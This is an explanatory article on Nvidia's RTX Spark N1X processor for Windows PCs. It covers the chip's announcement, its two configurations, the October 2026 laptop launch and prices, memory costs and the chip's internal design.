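# Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X chip and its October 2026 launch

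## What is RTX Spark N1X, and what did Nvidia announce in September 2026?

RTX Spark is Nvidia's brand for Windows laptops and small desktops that run on N1X, a processor Nvidia designed. Nvidia earns the vast majority of its money from data centres. In PCs it has mostly sold graphics processors, which sit beside a main processor from Intel or AMD. N1X does the work of both. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, presented it in Taipei on 1 June 2026. On 3 September, at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin, Nvidia announced an October launch and described two versions. The first computers went on sale on 16 October.

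Nvidia markets the chip mainly for running large AI models and agents on the PC itself. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks using files, applications and the web.

### What the chip combines

A CPU, or central processing unit, runs the operating system and most of the logic in ordinary programs. It has a small number of fast cores, each good at working through a long and varied list of instructions. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. This suits graphics, which repeats the same calculation for millions of pixels, and AI models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Nvidia calls these units CUDA cores, after CUDA, its software platform for programming GPUs. If a specification lists 20 CPU cores and 6,144 CUDA cores, the two counts are therefore not directly comparable.

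A system on a chip combines the CPU, GPU and supporting circuits in one component, as in phones and Apple's recent Macs. Nvidia prefers the word "superchip", which Fortune (2026) explained as a combined CPU and GPU.

The combination matters for AI mostly because of memory. A conventional laptop with an Nvidia GPU has two memories, one for the CPU and a smaller one for the GPU. An AI model runs at full speed only if it fits in the GPU's memory; otherwise part of it has to move back and forth over a slower link. RTX Spark has unified memory, a single pool that both processors use. ProPakistani's *Nvidia Is Already Planning RTX Spark Successors* (2026) gives this as the reason the chip suits large models better than traditional laptops do.

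In its press release for the June unveiling, NVIDIA (2026) said that RTX Spark can run language models with 120 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, these take up about 60GB. That is far more than a laptop GPU's own memory holds, but it fits in a 128GB memory pool. Windows and every open program also use that pool, so some of it is always unavailable to the model.

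N1X's CPU uses Arm's instruction set, the list of basic commands that its cores can carry out. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Declares That PCs Are About to Get Their First ‘Reinvention’* describes Arm as the power-efficient design found in iPhones. Intel and AMD processors use a different instruction set, x86, and an Arm core cannot directly run programs compiled for it. Microsoft therefore makes a separate version of Windows, called Windows on Arm, with an emulator named Prism that translates x86 programs so they can run, though usually more slowly. Before RTX Spark, Qualcomm was in effect the only company supplying processors for Windows on Arm PCs, and heise's *RTX Spark* (2026) noted that Qualcomm's Snapdragon X processors would "finally have competition".

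Running AI "on device" means that the model is stored on the PC and runs on the PC's own chip. A cloud service such as ChatGPT instead sends the user's text to a data centre, which returns the answer. Running AI locally avoids a charge for each use and appeals to organisations that are not allowed to send sensitive data to anyone else. TechRadar's *Lenovo just put NVIDIA's Arm superchip in two Yoga laptops* (2026) identifies these organisations as likely buyers.

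An agent on an RTX Spark PC may well do part of its work in the cloud, although Nvidia promises on its product page that "it all stays local". According to the June release, OpenShell, Nvidia's software for controlling agents, can send some queries to local models and disguise personal information in those that go to cloud models.

### From the leaks to a launch month

Rumours of an Nvidia processor for PCs had circulated since 2023. On 10 June 2025, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA N1x is the Company's Arm Notebook Superchip* (2025) reported firmer evidence, an entry in the public results database of Geekbench, a widely used benchmark program. The entry was for a prototype HP laptop running Linux on a 20-core processor labelled "NVIDIA N1x". It scored 3,096 points on one core and 18,837 on all cores. heise's *Nvidia's PC processor N1X in Geekbench* put AMD's top desktop model at around 3,400 points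 on the single-core test, so the prototype was within 10% of it.

At the end of July, another entry listed 6,144 CUDA cores, as many as in Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070 graphics card. Kundu reported this in *Nvidia N1X AI PC chip leaks*, along with a tip that the chip would launch in 2026. The core counts and launch year proved correct.

The reason for the delay is less certain, and neither of the explanations heise reported comes from Nvidia. In 2025, heise wrote that possible design errors were delaying the GB10, the closely related chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark, and might also be delaying N1X. DGX Spark, a small Linux computer for AI developers, reached its first customers that autumn. By June 2026, heise was pointing to Windows, which reportedly still had significant underlying problems on the new chip.

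Huang unveiled RTX Spark on 1 June at GTC Taipei, Nvidia's own conference, which coincided with the Computex trade fair. Nvidia promised laptops and compact desktops "this fall" from Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI, with Acer and Gigabyte "to follow". The laptops would have 14- to 16-inch screens, be as thin as 14 millimetres and weigh as little as three pounds. Most of the laptops on stage stayed closed, and heise expected no working ones in the exhibition halls. Some manufacturers privately told heise that the launch would be in September or October, but as late as the Gamescom games fair in the last week of August, Nvidia still said only "this fall".

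### What Nvidia said at IFA

On 3 September, NVIDIA narrowed the launch window from a season to a month. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026), the company's blog post for the fair, lists the arrival as October, and Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026) adds that the exact timing would depend on each PC maker.

The other news was that buyers would have a choice of two configurations. Nvidia's post describes only the larger one. The smaller one appeared on Nvidia's website, according to TechSpot, and both Windows Central and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* printed the two side by side:

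| | 20-core N1X | 18-core N1X |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 20 | 18 |
| CUDA cores in the GPU | 6,144 | 5,120 |
| Unified memory | 24 to 128GB | 24 or 32GB |
| Computers | Laptops and compact desktops | Laptops only |

The two configurations differ much more in memory than in core counts. The 18-core version has a tenth fewer CPU cores and a sixth fewer CUDA cores than the 20-core version. But as announced in September, it was limited to 32GB of memory, too little for a 120-billion-parameter model that needs 60GB, and running such models was the use Nvidia advertised most. Nvidia has since raised the limit to 64GB. The 20-core version does not guarantee enough memory either, since a PC maker could pair it with as little as 24GB. For a buyer who wants to run large models, memory therefore matters more than core count.

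Nvidia also repeated its June claim of one petaflop of AI performance, or 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, which applies only to very low-precision 4-bit numbers. In the blog post, Nvidia gives this figure for the 20-core chip. It also advertises "up to 1.9x faster local inference" (running a finished model), but it obtained that gain with new software on a GeForce RTX 5090, a separate and much larger graphics card, not on RTX Spark.

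Nvidia gave no prices. Windows Central supposed that the 18-core version would allow laptops closer to $2,000, which was the site's own estimate.

### Two names for one chip

Tom's Hardware reported from IFA that Nvidia was "now officially calling" the chip N1X, though Huang had been using versions of the name in public for a year. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang confirms the upcoming N1 APU* quotes him mentioning "a new Arm product that's called N1" at a joint press conference with Intel, which Intel's *Webcast Replay* (2025) dates to 18 September 2025. He also said there that this processor would go into DGX Spark, so he seems to have used "N1" for the whole family, including GB10. Early in 2026 he talked to reporters in Taiwan about both an N1X and an N1, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA teases 'major release' of a new chip*.

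Huang also used the name N1X on stage in June, when he told the keynote audience what "a computer equipped with 'N1X'" could do (Choi and Jeong, *Jensen Huang Declares Entry into the AI PC Market*, 2026). But Nvidia's press release of the same day mentions only RTX Spark. Asked about this at Computex, Huang said that "N1X was the project code name" (Tom's Guide, *I spoke to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about RTX Spark*, 2026). He added that the X distinguishes the chip from a smaller one called N1, and that Nvidia plans an N2X and an N3X.

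The past tense in Huang's answer suggests that Nvidia meant to drop the code name. If so, it changed its mind over the summer. Reports that date the name to 2025, June 2026 or September 2026 can all be right, depending on whether they mean the family name, the keynote or the official product label.

According to Huang, N1X and RTX Spark are the same thing, with RTX Spark as the brand, although Entrepreneur, relaying the broadcaster CNBC, described N1X as a chip "built into a new RTX Spark superchip". Nvidia's product page labels both configurations "RTX Spark N1X", so the 18-core version is not the smaller N1 that Huang mentioned.

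### Which computers the October date covered

Nvidia's blog post says the newly announced designs from Lenovo and Acer "join the existing six OEMs shipping in October", meaning the six computer manufacturers from its June release. Lenovo was already one of them, so at IFA it was adding detail and models to an existing commitment. The summary at the top of the post, which says RTX Spark arrives in October "with new Windows PCs from Lenovo and Acer", gives the misleading impression that those two companies were launching the platform.

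Acer was not one of the six, and its desktop was further from sale than the summary implies. Nvidia calls it a "concept" in its post. Acer (2026) calls it a "design" in its press release and says it will announce the availability of its RTX Spark devices "at a future date". Nvidia's sentence can be read as putting Lenovo's new Yogas in the October group, but Thurrott's *IFA 2026* (2026) listed both their prices and their availability as still to be determined.

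Lenovo had teased the first of its two laptops, the Yoga Pro 9n, earlier in the year, according to Engadget's *Lenovo unveils two Yoga laptops with NVIDIA's RTX Spark*. It is a conventional clamshell with a 15.3-inch OLED screen (TechSpot's figure of 16 inches appears to be a mistake), which has a resolution of 2,560 by 1,600 pixels and a refresh rate of up to 165Hz. Lenovo offers it with up to 128GB of memory and 4TB of storage. It weighs 3.64 pounds (1.65 kilograms) and has a 92.5 watt-hour battery, two USB4 ports, two USB-A ports and an HDMI output.

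The Yoga 9n 2-in-1 has a 16-inch touchscreen that folds back so the laptop can be used as a tablet. Thurrott gives its resolution as 2,880 by 1,600 pixels, but Notebookcheck's *Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 brings RTX Spark hardware* (2026) gives 2,880 by 1,800, and only the second matches the screen's 16:10 shape. Lenovo aims the laptop at people who draw, and its pen works on both the display and the touchpad. It is heavier than the Yoga Pro 9n, at 4.28 pounds (1.94 kilograms), and has a slightly larger battery, at 99.99 watt-hours. Both laptops use the full 6,144-core GPU, but the 2-in-1 supports at most 64GB of memory and 2TB of storage. A 60GB AI model would leave almost no memory for Windows, so only the Yoga Pro 9n is realistic for running the largest models that Nvidia talks about.

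Acer's machine is called the SFF RTX Spark, where SFF stands for "small form factor". Acer said it was designing the machine to deliver up to one petaflop and up to 128GB of memory, but gave few other details. Alderson (2026), in *Acer launches new compact desktop PC globally with 128 GB RAM*, used the promotional pictures to identify one HDMI port, one Ethernet port and four USB-C ports, which also supply the computer's power. it-daily's *Acer Presents RTX Spark PC with 128 Gigabytes of Memory* (2026) describes it as a rival to Apple's Mac Studio, but the comparison is hard to judge without a price for Acer's computer.

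No one at the fair could check how fast these computers were. In Tom's Guide's hands-on account of the convertible (2026), the reporter liked the slim body and the pen input but "wasn't able to get a taste of what RTX Spark is capable of". Tom's Hardware said it would need machines of its own to test the agents, the games and Nvidia's promise of "all-day battery life".

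## When did the computers go on sale, and what do they cost?

Nvidia kept its October date for laptops. On 7 October 2026 it held a joint event with Microsoft in San Francisco, where Huang appeared with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and Nvidia launch Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark* reported that pre-orders opened that day and that devices would ship on 16 October. Timm's *RTX-Spark-Preise* noted that PC makers were not allowed to publish detailed specifications or prices until 8 pm German time that day.

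The cheapest laptops cost about $2,600. A Microsoft laptop with 128GB of memory, the amount that features in most of Nvidia's advertising, costs $5,900.

### Who shipped in October

All six manufacturers named in Nvidia's June announcement had a laptop ready for the launch. TechSpot's *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* (2026) lists Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, the Dell XPS 16, the HP OmniBook Ultra 16, the Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n, the MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ and the Asus ProArt P16 as shipping on 16 October. Asus also took pre-orders for a smaller model, the ProArt P14.

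Not every shop had stock at launch. On 16 October, Windows Central warned in *The RTX Spark has launched, and Antonline is selling laptops* that some of the American retailer's offers were still pre-orders and others had not yet arrived. In Germany, Timm's price overview, *Preisübersicht*, last updated on 20 October, described the laptops as available.

Lenovo did not announce prices or release dates for its two laptops at the IFA fair in Berlin. A month later, the Yoga Pro 9n had a price and a release date, and Antonline was listing two versions of it on launch day. One of them used the 18-core chip, although Lenovo had presented the laptop at IFA with the full 20-core chip.

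Lenovo's other model, the convertible Yoga 9n 2-in-1, seems to have gone on sale later. It is missing from TechSpot's list for 16 October, and Timm quotes a statement from MSI calling its own Prestige the first available convertible of the new generation. MSI has an interest in saying so, but it would be unlikely to make that claim if Lenovo's convertible were already on sale.

Acer had no machine in the first wave. Nvidia had said in June that Acer and Gigabyte would follow the other six, and neither appears in the 9 October list of laptop pre-orders in GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99*. Acer also had not set a date for the desktop it showed in September.

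Nvidia's September announcement promised both laptops and compact desktops for October, but the desktops slipped. Microsoft's compact desktop for software developers, the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, went up for pre-order with everything else on 7 October. Tom's Hardware's report can be read as saying that it would also ship on the 16th, but Rißka writes in *Microsoft × Nvidia* that sales would start in November, only in the United States and only through Microsoft. Rißka guessed that other countries would have to wait until 2027.

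### Prices by model

These are the prices at launch in October. American prices exclude sales tax, while German prices include 19% value-added tax, which explains part of the gap between the dollar and euro figures. Rows marked "cheapest version" show the maker's starting price in the United States.

| Computer | Version | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 18-core, 24GB, 512GB storage | $2,599 / €2,899 |
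| Surface Laptop Ultra | 18-core, 24GB, 1TB | €3,399 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 18-core, 32GB, 1TB | $3,300 / €3,759 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 18-core, 48GB, 1TB | €4,599 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 20-core, 32GB, 1TB | $3,700 / €4,239 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 20-core, 128GB, 1TB | $5,900 / €6,879 |
| Asus ProArt P14 | Cheapest version (18-core) | $2,600 |
| Asus ProArt P16 | Cheapest version | $3,400 |
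| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | 18-core, 32GB, 1TB | $3,000 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | 20-core, 64GB, 2TB | $4,500 |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | Cheapest version | $3,200 |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | Cheapest version | $3,300 |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | 20-core, 32GB, 1TB | €3,449 |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | 20-core, 128GB, 2TB, better screen | €7,999 |
| Dell XPS 16 | Cheapest version | $3,799 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 20-core, 128GB, 2TB | $6,000 |

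In Malaysia, SoyaCincau's *MSI Prestige N16 Flip A+ with NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X now available* (2026) reported pre-orders for the MSI from RM19,699.

Starting prices are a poor guide to which maker is cheapest, because the cheapest versions have such different specifications. The Surface ties with the small Asus for the lowest starting price in the table, but the Surface at that price has 24GB of memory and a 512GB drive. It is more expensive than its rivals when the specifications match. At Antonline, an 18-core Surface with 32GB and 1TB cost $300 more than a Yoga Pro 9n with the same chip, memory and storage. In Germany, the 20-core Surface with 32GB and 1TB cost €790 more than the equivalent MSI.

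The price order reverses at the top of the range, where the 128GB MSI costs €1,120 more than the 128GB Surface. The MSI has twice the storage, though, and a sharper screen that is not available on its two cheaper versions.

The Dev Box's price is harder to explain. It costs $100 more than the 128GB Surface laptop and has 2TB of storage instead of 1TB, but it has no screen, keyboard or battery.

### What each step of memory costs

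Microsoft's price list is the best one for working out the cost of memory. As Windows Central's *I looked at every Surface Laptop Ultra configuration* points out, every version has the same 15-inch mini-LED screen, the same ports and the same case. Any difference in price therefore comes from the chip, the memory or the drive, and for most of the range it is possible to change one at a time:

| Upgrade | Germany | United States |
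|---|---|---|
| Storage from 512GB to 1TB | €500 | $700 together with the next step |
| Memory from 24 to 32GB | €360 | (included above) |
| Chip from 18 to 20 cores | €480 | $400 |
| Memory from 32 to 128GB | €2,640 | $2,200 |

The American figures for the first three steps rely on Antonline's price for the 18-core version with 32GB; the rest are Microsoft's own.

In Germany, the most expensive RTX Spark Surface laptop costs €3,980 more than the cheapest. Memory accounts for €3,000 of the difference, and the faster chip accounts for €480.

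The price per gigabyte varies. The first 8GB upgrade costs €45 per gigabyte, while going from 32 to 128GB costs €27.50 per gigabyte. Going from 32 to 48GB on the 18-core version costs €52.50 per gigabyte, but that figure compares a retailer's price with Microsoft's. If Microsoft were only passing on what it pays for memory chips, each gigabyte should cost about the same. So at least some of the price of the small upgrades must be margin, or a way of steering people towards the larger versions.

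In the middle of the range, German buyers must choose between the 20-core chip with 32GB of memory for €4,239 and the slower 18-core chip with 48GB for €360 more. The 48GB version is probably the better buy for running large AI models.

N1X uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory that manufacturers normally solder to the circuit board, so the owner cannot add more later. The drive in the Surface is removable. Anyone trying to keep the price down would therefore do better to save on storage than on memory.

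### The memory shortage

Memory was already scarce and expensive when these computers arrived. A handful of companies make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the memory chips used in both PCs and servers, and AI data centres have been buying so much of it that less is left for PCs. The German site ComputerBase has a news category for the subject called "RAMageddon". The data centres that bring in most of Nvidia's revenue are therefore helping to push up the price of its new PCs.

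Microsoft was already dealing with the problem in June, when it added versions of its smaller Surface computers with only 8GB of memory, starting at $849. *Microsoft quietly launches 8GB RAM models of the Surface Pro* (Bowden, 2026) described this as an attempt to counter "skyrocketing prices". RTX Spark can't take the same approach because its main selling point is a large pool of memory. Even the smallest version has three times as much as those Surfaces.

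GamesRadar+ blames the shortage for the high prices of the new laptops, and Rißka attributes the price of the Dev Box partly to its large amount of memory. Neither estimates the effect on price, but Microsoft's price list implies a rough upper limit. Microsoft charges American buyers about $23 for each gigabyte added between 32 and 128GB. If it does not lose money on that upgrade, memory cannot be adding much more than $23 per gigabyte to the price of any Surface.

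At that rate, the 24GB in the cheapest Surface accounts for at most $550 of its $2,599 price, or about a fifth. The 128GB in the most expensive one accounts for up to $2,930 of $5,900, or about half. The shortage added less than these amounts, because memory already cost something before prices rose. It is therefore a much better explanation for the high prices of the large versions than for those of the small ones, where its effect is minor.

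### Are they too expensive?

In September, Windows Central speculated that the 18-core chip would allow laptops priced closer to $2,000. The cheapest ones cost about $600 more than that. By the estimate above, the base Surface would still cost slightly more than $2,000 if its memory were free, so the memory shortage alone does not explain the difference. Nvidia never promised such a price, and Windows Central may simply have underestimated what PC makers would charge for a new premium design.

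The prices are high compared with other laptops, but not extreme. GamesRadar+ puts the average price of a gaming laptop with Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070 Ti at about $2,600. That chip is a step above the RTX 5070, which Nvidia compares with RTX Spark, so someone who only wants to play games gets a nominally weaker GPU for the same money, but in a much thinner computer. TechSpot called the Surface expensive even next to the MacBook Pro, the Apple laptop it is meant to rival.

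The harshest comments concern the larger versions. WinFuture's *Surface Laptop Ultra* (2026) called some of Microsoft's prices "exorbitant", and Windows Central thought the 128GB version would be for "a select few". Windows Central recommended that most advanced users start with the 20-core version with 32GB, at $3,700. That is sensible for video editing or programming, but not for running the large AI models in Nvidia's advertising. Timm concluded from the same prices that the platform is clearly aimed at the AI market, even if it can also handle games and creative work.

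In *Is the Surface Laptop Ultra too expensive?*, Hunt (2026) gathered reactions from Windows enthusiasts the day after the prices came out and found them largely positive, with some detractors. One verdict was "Really not bad at all". These enthusiasts follow Surface news closely, and many may have expected worse after a year of rising memory prices.

Manufacturers lower prices mainly by using the 18-core chip, which Microsoft, Asus and Lenovo all put in their cheapest versions. It takes $400 off the price of a Surface. Microsoft's computers under $3,000 also have only 24GB of memory.

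## What is inside the chip?

The 20-core and 18-core versions of N1X share one design. Timm notes in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* that Nvidia first sold this design in 2025 as GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. Most of the detailed knowledge about N1X's interior comes from GB10, because engineers have had a year to measure it and take it apart.

### Two dies in one package

The chip has two dies (pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) in one package. NVIDIA (2025) described them in slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference. The "S-die" holds the CPU, the memory controller and the connections for storage, USB and displays, and the "G-die" holds the GPU.

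TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes both dies on a 3-nanometre process. The number names a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part of the chip. Newer generations fit more transistors into the same area and generally use less energy for the same work. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) called GB10 technically the most advanced Blackwell product at the time, partly because of its 3-nanometre process. Blackwell is the GPU generation that Nvidia also uses in its data centre chips and GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards.

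MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, designed the S-die. heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor* describes the die as commissioned work that combines MediaTek's own circuits with 20 cores from Arm and several blocks from Nvidia. Arm designed the cores, so Windows Latest's *First look at the Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1* (2026) is slightly wrong to call them "MediaTek-designed".

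Nvidia's name for the CPU, "Grace", is also a little misleading, because Nvidia's data centre processor of the same name uses a different family of Arm cores, called Neoverse (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia DGX Spark review*).

MediaTek's die holds the memory controller as well as the CPU, so a slow or unreliable controller would have held back Nvidia's GPU. According to ServeTheHome's account of Nvidia's own presentation, the first version of the silicon worked and needed no redesign. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 reports that design errors were delaying GB10.

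### The CPU

Ten of the 20 cores are Cortex-X925, a large, fast Arm design, and the other ten are Cortex-A725, which is slower but takes up less silicon. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip CPU Analysis*, based on a physical teardown, found this split on GB10's CPU die. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) gives the same split for RTX Spark, with a top speed of 4.1GHz.

The small cores run much more slowly. On a DGX Spark, Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* found 2.8GHz for the A725 cores and 3.9 or 4.0GHz for the X925 cores. For the HP prototype leaked in 2025, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new N1X AI PC chip performance leaked* reported a maximum of 2.81GHz, but also detailed results that reached 4.05GHz. The lower number matches the speed of the small cores, which probably explains the discrepancy.

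The cores form two clusters of ten. Chips and Cheese measured five X925 and five A725 cores in each cluster. It also found 8MB of level 3 cache in one cluster and 16MB in the other; this cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data. Tom's Hardware describes the same layout in its DGX Spark review. The measurements are better evidence than heise online's report that one cluster has all the X925 cores and the other all the A725 cores, or Nvidia's slides, which give each cluster 16MB of level 3 cache.

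Mixing the core types has a drawback that matters more in a laptop than in a desktop. Chips and Cheese argued that if all the fast cores were in one cluster, the operating system could more easily keep work in a single cluster and let the chip slow down or switch off the other.

Any company can license these Arm cores, whereas Apple designs its own. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark vs. Apple M5 Pro* did not describe using licensed cores as a weakness in itself. Android Authority's *NVIDIA RTX Spark explained* predicted strong performance from 20 cores working together, but said the chip might trail Apple's and Qualcomm's best in programs that use only a few cores.

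### The GPU and video engines

The full GPU has 6,144 CUDA cores in 48 blocks of 128. It also has Tensor Cores, which handle the matrix multiplications in AI models, and ray tracing cores, which calculate how light travels through a 3D scene.

Nvidia rates GB10's GPU at 31 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. A CUDA core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the rating implies a clock speed of about 2.5GHz:

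31 trillion ÷ (6,144 × 2) ≈ 2.5 billion cycles per second

That figure is for a chip with a 140-watt power limit. N1X has a much lower limit in laptops, so its GPU will often run more slowly there.

GB10's GPU has as many cores as a desktop GeForce RTX 5070, but Tom's Hardware lists 24MB of level 2 cache for it and 48MB for the RTX 5070. GB10's CPU and GPU also share 16MB of cache on the S-die, which partly makes up for the difference. The two GPUs differ more in memory speed.

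The GPU die also contains separate circuits for video. An encoder compresses video for recording or streaming, and a decoder decompresses it for playback or editing, which leaves the CUDA cores free for other work. Nvidia lists one ninth-generation encoder and one sixth-generation decoder for both versions of N1X, including the 18-core chip. The decoder supports a professional format called 4:2:2, which stores more colour detail than ordinary video. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X officially confirmed to arrive as the RTX Spark* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the chip can edit 4:2:2 video at 12K resolution.

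### How data gets from memory to the GPU

Suppose a photo editor opens a picture, brightens it on the CPU and then sharpens it on the GPU. On N1X, this happens roughly as follows:

1. The picture goes from the drive into the unified memory.
2. A CPU core requests some of the pixels. If they are not in the core's own caches, the request continues to the cluster's level 3 cache, then to the 16MB shared cache and finally to memory.
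3. The core brightens the pixels. For a while, the new values may exist only in its cache, while the memory still holds the old ones.
4. The program gives the GPU the address of the picture. The GPU's request crosses to the S-die over NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's connection between the two dies.
5. The hardware checks whether a CPU cache holds a newer version of the pixels and makes sure that the GPU receives it. Engineers call this coherency.
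6. The GPU sharpens the picture, and the CPU can read the result at the same address.

Data takes longer to reach a core when it is stored further away. On GB10, Chips and Cheese measured about 14 nanoseconds for an X925 core to get data from level 3 cache, around 42 from the shared cache and 113 from memory. The last figure is good for this type of memory, as AMD's Strix Halo, a competing chip with a large built-in GPU, took over 140.

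On a laptop with a separate Nvidia GPU, the program must also copy the picture from system memory to graphics memory before the GPU can work at full speed, and it usually has to copy the result back if the CPU needs it. Both copies travel over PCI Express, the standard connection for graphics cards and drives.

TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) cites Nvidia's claim that NVLink-C2C has five times the bandwidth of a full-width PCI Express 5 connection, or about 600GB/s counting both directions. PCI Express 5 therefore carries about 60GB/s each way, which would fill the 12GB of memory on an RTX 5070 in about a fifth of a second.

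That delay matters when a program constantly copies data back and forth, but hardly matters for a single picture or a model that fits on the card. For AI models too large for the card, the size of the shared pool matters more than the copying it avoids. Software written for separate graphics cards may still copy data from one part of N1X's shared memory to another until its developers remove that step. GB10's GPU even appears to the operating system as an ordinary PCI Express device, according to ServeTheHome.

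One drawback of sharing memory is that the CPU and GPU compete for it. When Chips and Cheese had GB10's GPU read from memory at 231GB/s, the CPU's wait for data rose from 113 nanoseconds to more than 351.

### How fast is the memory?

Memory bandwidth is the number of transfers per second multiplied by the amount of data in each transfer. Lenovo lists RTX Spark's LPDDR5X memory at 9,400 million transfers per second, which is also the maximum given in Nvidia's GB10 slides. The amount of data per transfer depends on the width of the memory bus, the set of data lines between the chip and its memory.

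GB10's bus is 256 bits wide. HotHardware gives the same width for the top RTX Spark configuration, and TechRadar gives it for an actual product, Lenovo's Yoga 9n 2-in-1. Since 256 bits are 32 bytes, the calculation for the 20-core chip is:

9,400 million × 32 bytes = 300.8 billion bytes per second, or about 301GB/s

The same calculation explains why Nvidia lists 273GB/s in the DGX Spark's specifications, although in its slides it gave about 301GB/s for the chip. Chips and Cheese found that the memory in a DGX Spark ran at 8,533 million transfers per second, and 8,533 million × 32 bytes is 273GB/s. At Lenovo's speed, N1X has 10% more bandwidth than the DGX Spark.

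| Chip or graphics card | Memory bandwidth | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 20-core N1X at Lenovo's memory speed | 301GB/s | Up to 128GB, shared |
| GB10 in the DGX Spark | 273GB/s | 128GB, shared |
| Desktop GeForce RTX 5070 | 672GB/s | 12GB, for the GPU only |
| Apple M5 Pro | 307GB/s | Up to 64GB, shared |
| Apple M5 Max | Up to 614GB/s | Up to 128GB, shared |

N1X has about the same memory bandwidth as the M5 Pro and roughly half that of the fastest M5 Max. The RTX 5070 has more than twice the bandwidth of N1X and does not share it with a CPU. The two have the same number of CUDA cores, but N1X's cores get data from memory more slowly, which is the main reason to be careful with comparisons based on core count. Bandwidth also largely determines how quickly a language model can generate answers.

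Some reports give a far higher memory bandwidth for N1X. Notebookcheck, for example, wrote that it "peaks at 600 GB/s" with NVLink. That is the combined speed, in both directions, of the link between the dies. Each direction carries about 300GB/s, almost exactly what the memory can deliver, so the link does not slow the GPU's access to memory, but it cannot make the memory faster.

These are all theoretical maximums. In Chips and Cheese's test, the DGX Spark's GPU reached 231GB/s, or 85% of the system's maximum. At the same percentage, the N1X would reach about 255GB/s.

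### What Nvidia changed from GB10

Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* simply describes RTX Spark as the GB10 chip paired with Windows on Arm. HotHardware calls the chips "fundamentally similar", with different configurations and tuning for lower power. The specifications support both descriptions:

| | GB10 in the DGX Spark | 20-core N1X | 18-core N1X |
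|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 10 fast, 10 small | 10 fast, 10 small | 18, reportedly 9 of each |
| CUDA cores | 6,144 | 6,144 | 5,120 |
| Maximum memory | 128GB | 128GB | 64GB |
| Power limit | 140W | 45–80W in laptops, 140W in desktops | 45–80W |
| Operating system | Linux | Windows 11 | Windows 11 |

GB10 already supported the faster memory, so it did not require a new design. The peak CPU speed is only about 0.1GHz higher than Chips and Cheese measured on the DGX Spark. The biggest changes are therefore the lower power limit and the software.

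Wccftech's *RTX Spark has altered Cortex-X925 cores to tackle PC workloads* reports one claim of a deeper change, from the YouTube channel Geekerwan. Geekerwan found that RTX Spark's cores were smaller than those in MediaTek's previous-generation silicon and that their power supply resembled the one in the newer Dimensity 9500, a phone chip. It suspects that MediaTek combined features of two phone chips so that the cores could sustain high speeds for longer. But Geekerwan compared the cores with those in phone chips, so its analysis does not show that N1X's cores differ from GB10's.

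The DGX Spark also has a ConnectX-7 network card for linking two of the computers so they can run larger models together. The card is not part of GB10.

### What the 18-core version loses

The 18-core version has 40 of the GPU's 48 blocks, so at the same clock speed its graphics and AI calculations would be up to a sixth slower. In June, HotHardware reported a rumour that it would have nine fast cores and nine small ones, one fewer of each. Nvidia's specification page lists only the total number of cores.

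The smaller version is probably the same silicon with some parts switched off. Chipmakers commonly do this to sell chips with a few faulty cores. The smaller version's memory bandwidth is less certain, because Nvidia's page lists neither a bus width nor a memory speed. If both match the 20-core version, its bandwidth is also 301GB/s.

Tom's Hardware listed the chip's memory limit as 32GB in September, and NVIDIA now lists it as 64GB. The increase probably needed no new silicon, because an 18-core Surface with 48GB was already on sale in October, and a month is too short to redesign a chip. The original limit was more likely a decision about which products to offer.

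The change makes the cheaper chip more useful for AI. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for a 32GB laptop but fits in 48GB. The 120-billion-parameter models in Nvidia's advertising are still impractical even with 64GB.

### Is there a third version?

Nvidia's specification page describes two versions of the chip in three columns. Two columns cover the 20-core and 18-core versions in laptops, and the third covers the 20-core version in desktops, where it has a higher power limit.

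The other variant mentioned in reports is the smaller N1, which Huang mentioned in June. Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia said lower-specification versions would follow. The details remain rumours. HotHardware had heard of two N1 configurations, with 12 or 10 CPU cores and 2,560 or 2,048 CUDA cores. Both would support up to 64GB of memory over a 128-bit bus. At 9,400 million transfers per second, that would give about 150GB/s, half of N1X's bandwidth.

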